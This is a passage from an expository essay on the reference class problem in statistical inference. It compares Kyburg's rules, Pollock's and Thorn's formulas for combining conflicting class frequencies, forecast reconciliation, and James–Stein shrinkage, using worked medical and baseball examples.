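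Kyburg and a Bayesian can disagree about the same case. Suppose 90% of patients with an illness recover, and our patient is in a hospital whose recovery rate is either 85% or 95%. We have no statistics on which rate is more likely. The hospital's interval, [0.85, 0.95], contains 0.90, so there is no conflict and Kyburg's answer is 0.90. For a Bayesian, the patient's probability of recovery must be 0.85q + 0.95(1 − q), where q is the probability that the hospital has the lower rate. This equals 0.90 only if q is exactly 1/2. If the higher rate were 91% instead of 95%, Kyburg's answer would still be 0.90, but q would have to be 1/6. A Bayesian can fairly ask what justifies setting q to 1/2 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

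Kyburg replies that Bayesians have a similar problem. Like Hájek, he complains that accepting any consistent probabilities gives almost no guidance on decisions. Bayesians who add a fixed starting point, such as treating q as 1/2, need a reason for choosing it. In Kyburg's system, the laws of probability apply to the statistics in the body of knowledge, and the rules then pick the statistics that apply to the individual. Peden's *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability* (2017) takes Kyburg's side and challenges the idea that Bayesian probability is the best basis for a theory of evidence.

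This is a good reply to a Bayesian who insists on a single value of q. It is weaker against one who allows every value of q from 0 to 1 and concludes that the probability of recovery is between 0.85 and 0.95. That interval doesn't depend on an invented opinion, and it still rules out some bets.

The urn inspected under special lighting is a more direct problem for Kyburg's rules. At most 51 of its 100 balls can be red, so its interval is [0, 0.51]. This contains 0.51, the frequency of red among all the company's balls, so the two statistics don't conflict. The strength rule then selects exactly 0.51, the highest value the urn allows. Thorn suggests that when the narrower class has only a vague statistic, we should form a precise estimate of its frequency and use that. For this urn, any sensible estimate would be below 0.51.

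### What happens if some of the evidence is wrong

A statement enters the body of knowledge if its chance of being wrong is below a small threshold. Some accepted statements will therefore be false, and we may want to know how much a conclusion depends on each accepted statement. In the original example with three classes of drivers, removing the figure for all drivers or the figure for the town leaves the answer at [0.10, 0.14]. Removing the figure for young urban drivers changes it to [0.05, 0.06].

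Haenni and colleagues propose to suppose each piece of evidence false in turn and measure how much of the original interval overlaps with the new one. The overlap is complete for the statistics on all drivers and on the town, and zero for the one on young urban drivers. A weakness of this measure is that a much vaguer answer can count as no change. If the program had the facts that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, but not that penguins are birds, it would return the cover of the two statistics, about [0.00, 0.90]. This interval contains all of the original [0.000, 0.005], so the overlap would be complete, although we would have lost almost all our information about whether Tweety flies.

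Teng and Wheeler's objection is different. They argue that we can't always change statements one at a time. If we suppose that somebody is not a driver, but still accept that they are a young urban driver and that all young urban drivers are drivers, we contradict ourselves, and any resulting change in the probability would be spurious. Teng and Wheeler instead adapt an established theory of belief revision to remove a statement together with enough of the others that it no longer follows from the rest.

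### The cost of finding the right class

Loui implemented Kyburg's early rules and found that most of the computation went into finding the classes an individual belongs to and checking which classes contain which. Testing whether two intervals conflict takes much less, so a program can do that first and look for subclasses only when there is a conflict. He also found that his program didn't need most of the set theory in Kyburg's system.

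Constructed classes take far more computation. According to the program's manual, the number of classes Loui's method produces can double with every relevant statistic. Ten statistics could produce about a thousand classes, and comparing each with every other takes about a million steps. In one test with four statistics, the full method returned [0.01, 0.67], while the fastest method in the program, which takes a cover, returned [0.10, 0.54].

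The system has to search the whole body of knowledge. Loui notes that relevant facts can come from many places and that a program can't easily process them in advance. He therefore recommends the system for problems such as diagnosis, where avoiding mistakes matters more than speed.

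## When neither reference class is narrower

A woman of sixty has diabetes and runs marathons. In the invented figures used earlier, 4% of women her age die within ten years, compared with 10% of those with diabetes and 2% of those who run marathons. The most useful statistic would be the death rate among women who both have diabetes and run marathons, but nobody has recorded it.

Suppose that 1,000 women of sixty have diabetes, 1,000 run marathons, and 20 do both. The deaths could fall in many ways, including these three:

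| Group | Women | Deaths, case 1 | Deaths, case 2 | Deaths, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and marathons | 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Diabetes only | 980 | 100 | 99 | 80 |
| Marathons only | 980 | 20 | 19 | 0 |

In each case 100 of the women with diabetes die and 20 of the runners die, so the recorded death rates are always 10% and 2%. But the death rate among the women who have diabetes and run is 0%, 5% or 100%, depending on the case.

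Exact counts can narrow this range. If 500 women did both, their death rate would be at most 4%, because only 20 runners die in total. Counts can even settle a case that looks open. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten spectators are boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The counts show that Alfred paid, though the paper presents this as a question that the evidence leaves open. If no one who paid were both a scout and a Canadian, there would be 11 payers instead of 10, so Alfred must have paid.

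Doctors rarely have such complete counts. They usually know the rates in two classes, perhaps the rate in the wider population, and nothing about the overlap.

### Drawing no conclusion, or giving a range

When neither reference class was narrower, Reichenbach drew no conclusion, like a sceptical reasoner faced with the Nixon diamond. He thought the only remedy was to collect statistics for the overlap of the two classes, and most later theories of direct inference agree.

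In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock (2007) objects that this can waste evidence. Suppose Bernard tests positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease. Two positive results should make the disease more likely than one would, so we should be able to say something useful about his chances.

Kyburg's cover rule gives a range of 2% to 10% for the woman with diabetes who runs marathons. But a cover never extends beyond the figures it comes from, which is a drawback in Bernard's case. Pollock's *Joint Probabilities* supposes that 10% of patients like Bernard have the disease, and that 40% of those who test positive on either of two tests have it. The cover of 40% and 40% is 40%, so a second positive result doesn't raise the probability.

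### Pollock's formula

To get a single number, we have to assume something about how the two classes are related. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Test B is positive for 120 of the ill patients and 80 of the healthy ones, so 60% of the patients who test positive on B are ill. Test C is positive for 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, so the figure for C is 50%.

Suppose the tests are independent among the ill patients, and also among the healthy ones. Test B detects 60% of the ill patients and test C detects 50%, so both detect 30%, or 60 patients. Test B gives false positives for 10% of the healthy patients and test C for 12.5%, so both give false positives for 1.25%, or 10 patients. Of the 70 patients who test positive on both, 60 are ill, a proportion of 0.857. This is higher than the proportion for either test alone, because each positive result is evidence of illness.

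We can derive a general formula using odds, the number of cases with a property divided by the number without it. Let a be the base rate, meaning the frequency in the wider population, and let r and s be the frequencies in classes B and C. In the example, the odds of illness are 200 to 800, or 1/4, in the population and 120 to 80, or 3/2, after a positive result on B. So a positive result on B multiplies the odds by 6. A positive result on C raises them from 1/4 to 1, which multiplies them by 4. If the tests are independent among the ill and among the healthy, we can apply both multipliers, which gives odds of 1/4 × 6 × 4 = 6. In symbols:

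odds in the overlap = [a/(1 − a)] × [r(1 − a)/((1 − r)a)] × [s(1 − a)/((1 − s)a)] = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r)(1 − s))

To turn odds into a probability, we divide them by themselves plus 1. This gives the formula that Pollock proposed:

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)

With a = 0.2, r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the formula gives 0.24/0.28 = 0.857, as before. For Bernard it gives 0.8. For the woman with diabetes who runs marathons it gives about 5%, because her diabetes raises the odds of death and her running lowers them again.

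### Why assume independence?

Pollock defends the assumption by counting possibilities. If we pick a subset at random from a set of ten million objects, it will almost certainly contain about half of them, because almost all the subsets are about that size. He proves similarly that, of all the ways to choose three sets in a very large population that fit the known frequencies a, r and s, almost all give a frequency in the overlap close to Y(r, s : a). He concludes that we should expect this value unless we have a reason to think otherwise.

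The argument is weakest where it moves from what holds in most arrangements to what holds in the actual one. Doctors choose tests because they are connected to a disease, and such connections often link the tests to each other. Pollock accepts a similar point about the simpler result on subsets. He thinks we can seldom use its default answer of one half in practice, since we usually ask how common a property is in a class because we suspect the two are connected. Thorn objects that the argument also supports too strong a conclusion. If a is 0.5, r is 0.4 and s is 0.6, it implies that we should be virtually certain that the frequency in the overlap is almost exactly 0.5, although we know nothing about the overlap.

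Pollock also tested the formula. Thirteen people each scanned 100 lists of 100 words for "box" and "cat", with five seconds per list. Not seeing a word was evidence that the list didn't contain it. For all 78 pairs of people and both words, Pollock measured how often the word was absent when both people had missed it, and compared this with the formula's prediction. The ratio of the measured figure to the predicted one averaged 0.995.

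This is encouraging, but the test was easy, because even a fairly strong correlation between the readers' misses would barely have affected the result. "Box" was absent from 60% of the lists. Suppose a reader spots the word in 80% of the lists that contain it and never reports it in a list that doesn't. When that reader doesn't see the word, it is absent 88% of the time, and when two such readers both don't see it, the formula predicts 97%. If the second reader were twice as likely as usual to miss the word when the first had missed it, the correct figure would be 95%.

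### When the evidence overlaps

The formula is exact when B and C are independent among cases with the property and among cases without it. If the evidence is correlated, the formula's answer can be far too extreme. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose inflammation causes false positives on both tests, so that 40 healthy patients test positive on both instead of 10.

| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Proportion ill |
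|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on B | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Positive on C | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Positive on both, if independent | 60 | 10 | 0.86 |
| Positive on both, with shared false positives | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

The results for each test on its own haven't changed, so the formula still gives 0.86. But the true figure is 0.60, so a positive result on C now adds nothing to what we know from B.

The error grows as the evidence accumulates. If a laboratory ran test B five times on the same blood sample, got five positives and treated them as independent, it would calculate odds of 1/4 × 6⁵, or 1,944 to 1. If the repeats always matched the first result, the correct odds would still be 3 to 2.

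Pollock corrects the formula by multiplying its odds by α/β. Here α is how many times more common C is among cases with the property that are also in B than among all cases with the property, and β is the same ratio for cases without the property. In the example, α is 1 and β is 4, so the odds fall from 6 to 1.5. But to find α and β we have to know how B and C overlap, which is the information we were missing.

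If B and C are causes, we have a reason to expect α to be below 1. Suppose 1% of a group die, and that half of the people who are poisoned die, as do half of those who are shot. The formula then gives a 99% chance of death for somebody who is both poisoned and shot. If the poison and the shot each have an independent 50% chance of killing the victim, the answer should be about 75%. Among people who died, learning that a person was shot makes it less likely that they were also poisoned, because the shooting already explains the death. Pollock therefore treats the formula's answer as an upper limit in such cases.

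Thorn finds the answer of 99% for these frequencies peculiar. It is too high for poison and bullets, but it makes sense for two independent tests. A test that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 50% is strong evidence, and a second test of the same strength should leave little doubt.

Pollock suggests dividing the cases to restore independence. A hospital could separate patients with the inflammation from those without it, apply the formula to each group, and combine the answers. This works only if the hospital has separate statistics for each group.

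The formula's result also depends heavily on the base rate. Pollock describes ten sensors, six of which report an event while four don't, with a base rate of 0.15, and he gives the resulting probability as 0.25. His formula gives a probability above 0.999 for that base rate, and 0.25 for a base rate of 0.5.

Choosing a base rate means choosing another reference class. If 8% of all adults die within ten years (an invented figure), using that rate instead of the 4% for women of sixty lowers the estimate for the woman with diabetes who runs marathons from about 5% to 2.5%. Women of sixty are the more specific class, so 4% is the better choice. But several classes may contain both B and C, with none inside another, and then we again can't choose by specificity.

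### Thorn's solution

Thorn argues that specificity alone can settle the case, without a base rate. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Among residents of south-facing apartments, 60% own cars, and among third-floor residents, 40% do. We know nothing about the residents in both groups.

Thorn applies the construction Loui used for baseball games to pairs of one south-facing and one third-floor resident who both own cars or both don't. If each group has ten residents, with six car owners in one group and four in the other, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs in which both own cars and 4 × 6 = 24 in which neither does, so both residents own cars in half of these pairs. Robert paired with himself belongs to this class, since he can't both own a car and not own one. Thorn concludes that the probability that Robert owns a car is 0.5.

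He justifies this by extending specificity to pairs. Every pair in the class satisfies the description "the first person lives in a south-facing apartment" and also meets further conditions, so the class of pairs is more specific than the class of south-facing residents. By the same reasoning, it is more specific than the class of third-floor residents. Someone who prefers more specific classes should therefore prefer the class of pairs to both.

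The argument depends on several assumptions:

- We know both frequencies precisely.
- We have no other useful statistics about a class containing the individual, apart from broader classes that specificity already tells us to ignore.
- We may treat an individual paired with himself as a typical pair.
- There is a limit on how many members a group may have in a reference class.

Thorn added the limit because of a referee's objection. Suppose the two frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, so the pairs give 0.5. We could instead form groups of three, taking one member from the first class and two from the second, and keep the groups whose members agree. This class is more specific than the class of pairs, but it gives 0.25 because it counts the evidence from the second class twice. Thorn replies that an even more specific class of triples, in which the second and third members are the same person, gives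 0.5 again. But we can use groups of four to override that class, and so on without end. With any finite limit on group size, the last class in this sequence gives 0.5.

Thorn admits that he has no direct and compelling argument for a limit. He argues indirectly that without a limit, no direct inference would be safe. Even if we knew only that 60% of a class had some property, we could pair the class with itself and get a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

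He argues that the answers are reasonable by pointing to four properties of the formula he shares with Loui, rs/(1 − r − s + 2rs). If the frequency of car owners in one class equals the frequency of non-owners in the other, it gives 0.5. If the evidence for owning a car is stronger than the evidence against, it gives more than 0.5. If one frequency is 0.5, it gives the other. If both are above 0.5, it gives a number higher than either. He relies on these results looking plausible and offers no simulation or comparison with data. He proved that narrower classes give more accurate forecasts on average when the classes are nested, but he proves nothing similar here.

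The third property is the most doubtful because, as with the young van drivers, 50% isn't neutral for every event. If 80% of all residents in Robert's building owned cars, both facts about him would be evidence against his owning one, and Pollock's formula would give 0.2. Thorn's method doesn't use the 80% figure because it comes from a broader class. The next table compares the three methods.

| Case | Base rate | Two frequencies | Cover | Pollock | Thorn |
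|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests B and C | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Bernard | 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes and marathons | 0.04 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Thorn's method makes Bernard less likely to be ill after two positive tests than after one, so specificity is a poor reason to discard the base rate. Pollock's answer is better here, provided the tests are independent. If we have reason to think they aren't, it is safest to follow Reichenbach and find out what happens in the overlap between the two classes.

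### Using the cases where two models disagree

Somebody who makes many forecasts can often account for many overlapping classes at once. A hospital, for example, might use a statistical model to predict how likely each of thousands of patients is to return within twelve weeks. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, a method for building a model whose average forecast matches the observed rate in each of a long list of classes.

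Matching the recorded rates doesn't determine the forecasts for individuals. In the example with diabetes and marathons, a model can match both rates whether it gives every woman in the overlap a 0% or a 100% chance of dying. Two models can match the same statistics but often give very different forecasts, which Roth and Tolbert call the reference class problem at scale. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use the disagreement to improve the models.

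Suppose two models, F and G, give forecasts that differ by more than 0.05 for 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide these patients into those for whom F gives the higher forecast and those for whom G does, and take the larger group. Suppose that F is higher for 1,200 of them, with an average forecast of 0.40, while G's average is 0.20.
2. Count the outcomes in this group. Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 patients return, a rate of 0.25. The rate can't be close to both averages, so at least one of the models must be wrong about the group.
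3. Correct a model that is wrong by shifting its forecasts. F is 0.15 too high on average, so subtract 0.15 from its forecast for each of the 1,200 patients, replacing any negative result with 0.
4. Compare the models again, and repeat until they differ by more than 0.05 for only a small share of patients.

If a model's forecasts for a group are too high by c on average, subtracting c from each of them lowers the mean squared error in that group by c². Here the error falls by 0.15² = 0.0225 within the group, or 0.0027 averaged over all 10,000 patients.

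This is also why the procedure ends. Suppose we count two forecasts as disagreeing when they differ by more than ε, and stop once the models disagree on at most a share ε of patients. Until then, the larger group contains at least a share ε/2 of all patients, and one model's average forecast for that group is off by more than ε/2. Correcting that model lowers its mean squared error by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8. Squared error can't fall below 0, so the number of corrections is limited.

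Roth and Tolbert give an example with ε = 0.05 and models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1. Leaving out constant factors, they estimate 800 rounds and at most 34,000 patient records for 95% confidence in the result. With a guaranteed drop in squared error of ε³/8 per round and two models to correct, the limit is 12,800 rounds, which a computer can still run easily. The number of records doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use about each patient. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) separates the two roles of ε, so a user can set ε for the size of a disagreement and α for the share of patients.

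The procedure applies Reichenbach's advice systematically, by collecting statistics for the class where the existing evidence conflicts. The models' disagreement identifies that class, so nobody has to choose it in advance. But the corrected model may be of a different type from the original. Correcting a simple decision tree, for example, can turn it into something much harder to read.

### Why a single case stays open

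The procedure needs a group large enough for us to count outcomes. Only 20 women in the example have diabetes and run marathons, about 1% of the women in the two classes. If two models disagree only about these women and ε is 0.05, the procedure stops before correcting either model. We could choose a smaller ε, but the amount of data needed rises steeply as ε shrinks, and a single woman will only ever have one outcome.

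Roth and colleagues discuss this limit through an imaginary man, Kasey. Two reconciled models agree about 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%, and the guarantee gives him no reason to accept either forecast. They suggest that an institution can treat such people differently because there are few of them, for example by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using the forecast more favourable to them. This is a sensible policy, but it doesn't determine Kasey's probability.

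The models may agree about a person and both be wrong. Suppose that it rains on half of all days. The chance of rain might be 1/2 every day, or the rainy days might have been chosen at random in advance. Roth and colleagues point out that no record of past weather could distinguish these possibilities. If two models both forecast 1/2, the procedure would have nothing to correct. But if a third model predicted new days more accurately, we would have to give up the forecast of 1/2.

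## Blending narrow and broad classes by shrinkage

The argument for the narrowest class assumed that we know its frequency exactly. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients die, but the hospital has treated only ten patients with a rare complication, and seven of them died. The true death rate for the complication is probably above 30%, but few doctors would bet that it is 70%. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, quotes John Venn, who thought that we ignore very narrow classes for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason", because they contain too few cases to give a useful average.

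Whether to use the narrow class depends on two quantities.

- **τ²** is the variance of the true rates between classes. If the classes average 30% and typically differ from this by 10 percentage points, τ² is 0.1² = 0.01.
- **σ²** is the variance of individual outcomes within a class. If we write 1 for a death and 0 for a survival, a class with a rate of 30% has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

We can then compare three ways of estimating a class's true rate from n cases, assuming that we know the broad average precisely.

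- **Use the narrow average.** Averaging n independent cases divides their variance by n, so the expected squared error is σ²/n. With ten cases this is 0.021.
- **Use the broad average.** The error is the gap between the class's rate and the overall rate, and the mean square of this gap is τ², or 0.010.
- **Blend them.** Give the narrow average a weight of w and the broad average a weight of 1 − w. The two errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

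The best weight is w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), and the blend's error is then

(τ² · σ²/n) / (τ² + σ²/n).

The blend's error equals the narrow average's error multiplied by w, and also the broad average's error multiplied by 1 − w. Both multipliers are below 1, so the blend has a smaller error than either average. With ten cases, w is 0.32 and the blend's error is 0.0068. The estimated death rate for the complication is 0.32 × 70% + 0.68 × 30%, or about 43%.

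| Cases in the narrow class | Error of narrow average | Error of broad average | Error of blend | Weight on narrow average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.0081 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0068 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.010 | 0.0017 | 0.83 |

We can combine a narrow class with a broader one by moving the narrow class's estimate part of the way towards the broader average. This is called shrinkage, and the estimate moves further when the narrow class has less data. If we had to choose one class instead, the narrow one would be better only with more than σ²/τ² = 21 cases. The shrinkage formula doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so it also applies to a noisy correction in an estimate of a neural network's output.

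### Counting the broad class as extra cases

A Bayesian can reach the same answer by counting. Suppose the broad rate of 30% counts as 20 cases, with 6 deaths and 14 survivals. Adding the 7 deaths and 3 survivals among the patients with the complication gives 13 deaths in 30 cases, or 43%.

Mathematically, the doctor starts with a beta distribution for the class's death rate, with parameters 6 and 14. Its mean is 0.3 and its variance is 0.01, the same as τ² above. The broad average counts as 20 cases here. The earlier calculation gave 21 because it used 0.21 for σ², which was slightly too high. When rates vary between classes, the average variance within a class is a little lower, here 0.20.

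A hierarchical model treats the classes' rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the classes together. The documentation for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, distinguishes three approaches. No pooling treats the classes as unrelated and gives 70% for the complication, while complete pooling treats them as identical and gives 30%. Partial pooling lies between them and pools less when the classes vary more.

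Partial pooling also avoids the sudden jumps in Kyburg's system. In the X-ray example, where half the narrow group died, increasing that group from 16 patients to 20 changed Kyburg's interval for the probability of death from [0.26, 0.34] to [0.27, 0.73]. If the broad rate is given the weight of 20 cases, the blended estimate moves only from 0.39 to 0.40.

Wallmann argues that Kyburg and Teng were also wrong to treat all the values in an interval alike. Finding a property in 8 of 16 sampled members of a class is about 3,500 times more likely if the true rate is 50% than if it is 10%. Wallmann therefore uses the broad class to set the starting distribution and revises it with a sample from the narrow class, so the broad class matters less as the sample grows.

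Shrinkage needs a value for how much rates differ between classes. Thorn and Pollock derive their answers from arbitrary subsets of the broad class, whose rates hardly differ when the subsets are large. In one of Wallmann's calculations, a class of 1,000 has a rate of 25%, and 95% of its 100-member subsets have rates between 17% and 33%. If we started from this distribution, even a large sample from the narrow class would barely change the estimate.

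Wallmann replies that people choose reference classes they suspect have some causal connection with the outcome, not arbitrary ones. American smoking rates, for example, vary strongly with age, education and poverty. He would use the spread of rates among the classes people actually choose, but he leaves measuring it to further research.

### The James–Stein estimator

Statisticians can often estimate the spread from the classes in front of them. Suppose we measure k unrelated quantities once each, and every measurement has a normally distributed error with variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, which gives a total expected squared error of k. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that when k is at least 3, another method has a lower total expected error whatever the true values are. He and Willard James published a simple version in 1961:

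estimate = guess + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (measurement − guess)

The guesses are fixed in advance, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the guesses. For 18 quantities, the obvious method has a total expected error of 18. The James–Stein method has a total of 2 if every guess is exactly right, at most 10.5 if every true value is 1 away from its guess, and at most 16.6 if every true value is 3 away. The benefit shrinks as the guesses get worse but never reaches zero.

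The formula blends each measurement with its guess, using an estimated weight. If the true values vary around the guesses with variance τ², the measurements vary around them with variance τ² + 1, because measurement error adds 1. The ideal weight on the guess is therefore 1/(τ² + 1), and (k − 2)/S is an estimate of it.

The theorem doesn't assume that the true values come from a common distribution, and Stigler (1990) finds explanations that rely on this assumption unsatisfying. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, draw on his work to give another explanation. On a plot of the true values against the measurements, using each measurement as the estimate corresponds to a line with a slope of 1. But the highest measurements are usually high partly by luck, so the line that best predicts the true values is flatter, and shrinkage approximates that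 line.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average (the proportion of at-bats that are hits) for the rest of the season. They chose Roberto Clemente because he was exceptionally good and would make the test harder. The other 17 were all the players for whom the *New York Times* reported exactly 45 at-bats in either of two weeks.

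Efron and Morris rescaled the players' batting averages so that each had a variance of about 1, then shrank them towards the group average, which requires at least four quantities. The estimated weights were 0.791 on the group average and 0.209 on the player's own. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, and shrinkage predicted better for 15 of the 18 players.

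Most of this gain came from using the broad class at all. Predicting the group average for every player would have given a total error of about 5.7 on the published figures, so a player's own record after 45 at-bats added little to what we knew about players in general.

### Which classes to pool

Partial pooling assumes that the classes are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data we have no reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another. Deciding which classes are exchangeable is itself a reference class problem. Clemente could count as a major league player, an outfielder or a star, and each group has a different average to shrink towards.

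Stein's theorem doesn't help us choose the group. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example in which Efron and Morris add the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the list of batting averages. Shrinkage still has a lower total expected error than using the unadjusted measurements. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the method shrinks this figure towards the group average of about 27%. But it would also shrink the domestic share of 60% towards about 27%, and the two estimates would then add up to less than 100%.

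However, the theorem only guarantees a reduction in total error, and the reduction is small unless the true values are close together. We can use background knowledge to judge when they are. Average heights in northern European countries are probably similar, so pooling them should improve nearly every estimate. Vassend and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who considers the quantities unrelated has no reason to pool them, even to reduce the total error. They call the question of when to pool "an important open problem in statistics".

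Efron and Morris also give an example where background knowledge suggests a division. They simulated a standard statistical test to find how often it wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at 17 different sample sizes, with 500 runs for each. The test is supposed to do this 5% of the time, but they expected the true rates to be closer to 5% for larger samples because the approximation behind the test improves with sample size. This is a reason to shrink the estimates for larger samples more. They could check the results because they had calculated the true rates separately.

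| Method | Total error |
|---|---|
| Use each simulated rate | 18.9 |
| Assume 5% for every sample size | 23.4 |
| Shrink all 17 rates towards 5% together | 10.2 |
| Shrink small and large sample sizes separately | 9.9 |
| Shrink them separately, with a stronger pull | 8.9 |

Pooling all the classes removed nearly half the error, and dividing them into sensible groups reduced it slightly more. But dividing them further leaves fewer classes in each group for estimating the spread.

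### Exceptional classes

Shrinkage can lower the total error while making the estimate for an unusual class worse. Clemente's average after 45 at-bats was .400, and the method shrank it to .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. With 18 players, shrinkage can multiply the expected error for a single player by as much as 4.6.

Efron and Morris reduce this risk with "limited translation", which restricts how far an estimate can move from the class's own average. In one version, no player's estimate moves by more than 0.68 standard deviations. This lowers the worst expected error for a single player from 4.6 to 1.52 times that of the unshrunken estimate, and keeps 80% of the total benefit. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, close to what he achieved.

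The limit can also make estimates less accurate. Thurman Munson hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 afterwards, so his estimate needed more shrinkage, but the limit held it at .218, compared with .244 under the ordinary method. The limit raised the total error for the 18 players from 5.01 to about 5.8, although a looser limit reduced it to about 4.5.

Efron and Morris knew from other seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter, so he wasn't exchangeable with the other players. Somebody who knows this can leave him out of the pool, as Vassend and colleagues suggest, or shrink his average towards his own past record. Without such specific information, his .400 might have come from an ordinary player having a lucky month, and shrinking it is the best policy on average for players with that record.

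Whether to blend also depends on whose errors we care about. An insurer covering thousands of patients will want the lowest total error, but a patient with a rare complication gains nothing from better estimates for other patients. Vassend and colleagues conclude that whether to minimise the total error or the error of each estimate is a pragmatic choice, which the evidence alone can't settle. The conflict is weaker if the classes are drawn from a common distribution, as the model assumes, because blending then also minimises the expected error for a class we know nothing unusual about.

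### When the spread is uncertain

The blend depends on an estimate of τ², and overestimating τ² has different consequences from underestimating it. Suppose again that the narrow class has ten cases, so its average has an error of 0.021.

| True τ² | Assumed τ² | Error of blend | Error of broad average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0068 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0092 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
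| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.100 |

If the true value is 0.01, a blend based on an estimate ten times too low or too high is still better than the narrow average. But if classes vary much more than we think, as in the last row, the blend is more than twice as bad as the narrow average. So we should be especially careful not to underestimate the spread.

With many classes, the data usually rule out such large mistakes. Efron and Morris analysed the rate of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood samples from 5,171 people. They compared each city's rate with the rate expected for its age distribution. The city with the highest figure was 29% above expectation, but its sample was small and its standard deviation was 30 percentage points. The next was 21% above, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Shrinkage reversed their order, putting the first city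 only 3.5% above expectation and the second 19% above.

They estimated τ² as 0.012, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.037. Across this range, the expected error of the unshrunken rates was about two to seven times that of the blend. The two methods would have had the same expected error only if τ² had been 0.065. With only three or four cities, the plausible range would be much wider, and the result would depend far more on what the statistician assumed about the spread beforehand.

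Clinical trials face this problem because they often have few subgroups with few patients in each. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a non-binding draft guide for companies. According to Healthcare Economist (2026), it describes how hierarchical models can stabilise subgroup estimates, such as a drug's effect in each region, by pulling them partway towards the overall effect. One of its examples is a large trial of the cardiovascular effects of liraglutide, a diabetes drug. If a drug worked differently in one region, the method would make that region look more like the others, so a company using it needs a medical reason to think that the regions are similar.

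## Why a partly refined estimate can be less accurate

A correct argument can move an estimate away from the truth, as the proof about √101 did in the example of the twenty digits. Sometimes this is only bad luck. In other cases, the arguments we leave out tend to cancel the ones we include, so using only some of the arguments makes the estimate less accurate on average.

### Bad luck

Christiano and colleagues (2022) give a simple case. The numbers A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we have no reason to expect either value, so we estimate that A + B + C is 0. Then somebody proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. There are four possibilities for B and C:

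| B | C | True sum | Error of the estimate 0 | Error of the estimate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2, but it makes the estimate worse in the last case.

An estimator can avoid this only by staying at 0 and ignoring the proof, because raising the estimate by any amount, even to 0.1, moves it further from −1, and lowering it moves it further from 1 and 3. But a reasonable estimator should estimate A as 1 once it has the proof, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, which here is 1 + 0 + 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore did not include steady improvement in their list of requirements.

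This is the same kind of bad luck as in the hospital, where the narrower death rate was a worse forecast for some patients.

### When the omitted corrections cancel the included ones

Suppose a neuron adds three inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of +0.5, inputs 1 and 3 have a correlation of −0.5, and inputs 2 and 3 are uncorrelated. We want the neuron's average output, which is 0.399 times the standard deviation of the sum.

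The variance of the sum is 3, plus twice each correlation that we take into account.

| Correlations included | Variance of the sum | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.691 |
| Inputs 1 and 2 only | 4 | 0.798 |
| Inputs 1 and 3 only | 2 | 0.564 |
| All | 3 | 0.691 |

The crudest estimate is exactly right because the two correlations cancel. An analyst who accounts for only one of them gets a less accurate estimate, even though that information about the neuron is true and relevant.

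This could also be bad luck, but it could have a cause. Input 1 might be half of input 2 minus half of input 3, plus some unrelated noise, which would produce exactly these correlations. If other neurons have the same structure with a different number in place of one half, their two correlations will have a different size but will still cancel. An analyst who always includes one correlation and omits the other will then be wrong every time.

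To see when a partial correction helps, let a be the correction we include and b the total of the corrections we omit, so that the true value is the crude estimate plus a + b. The crude estimate has an error of a + b. If we include a, the error is b. The squared error therefore falls by

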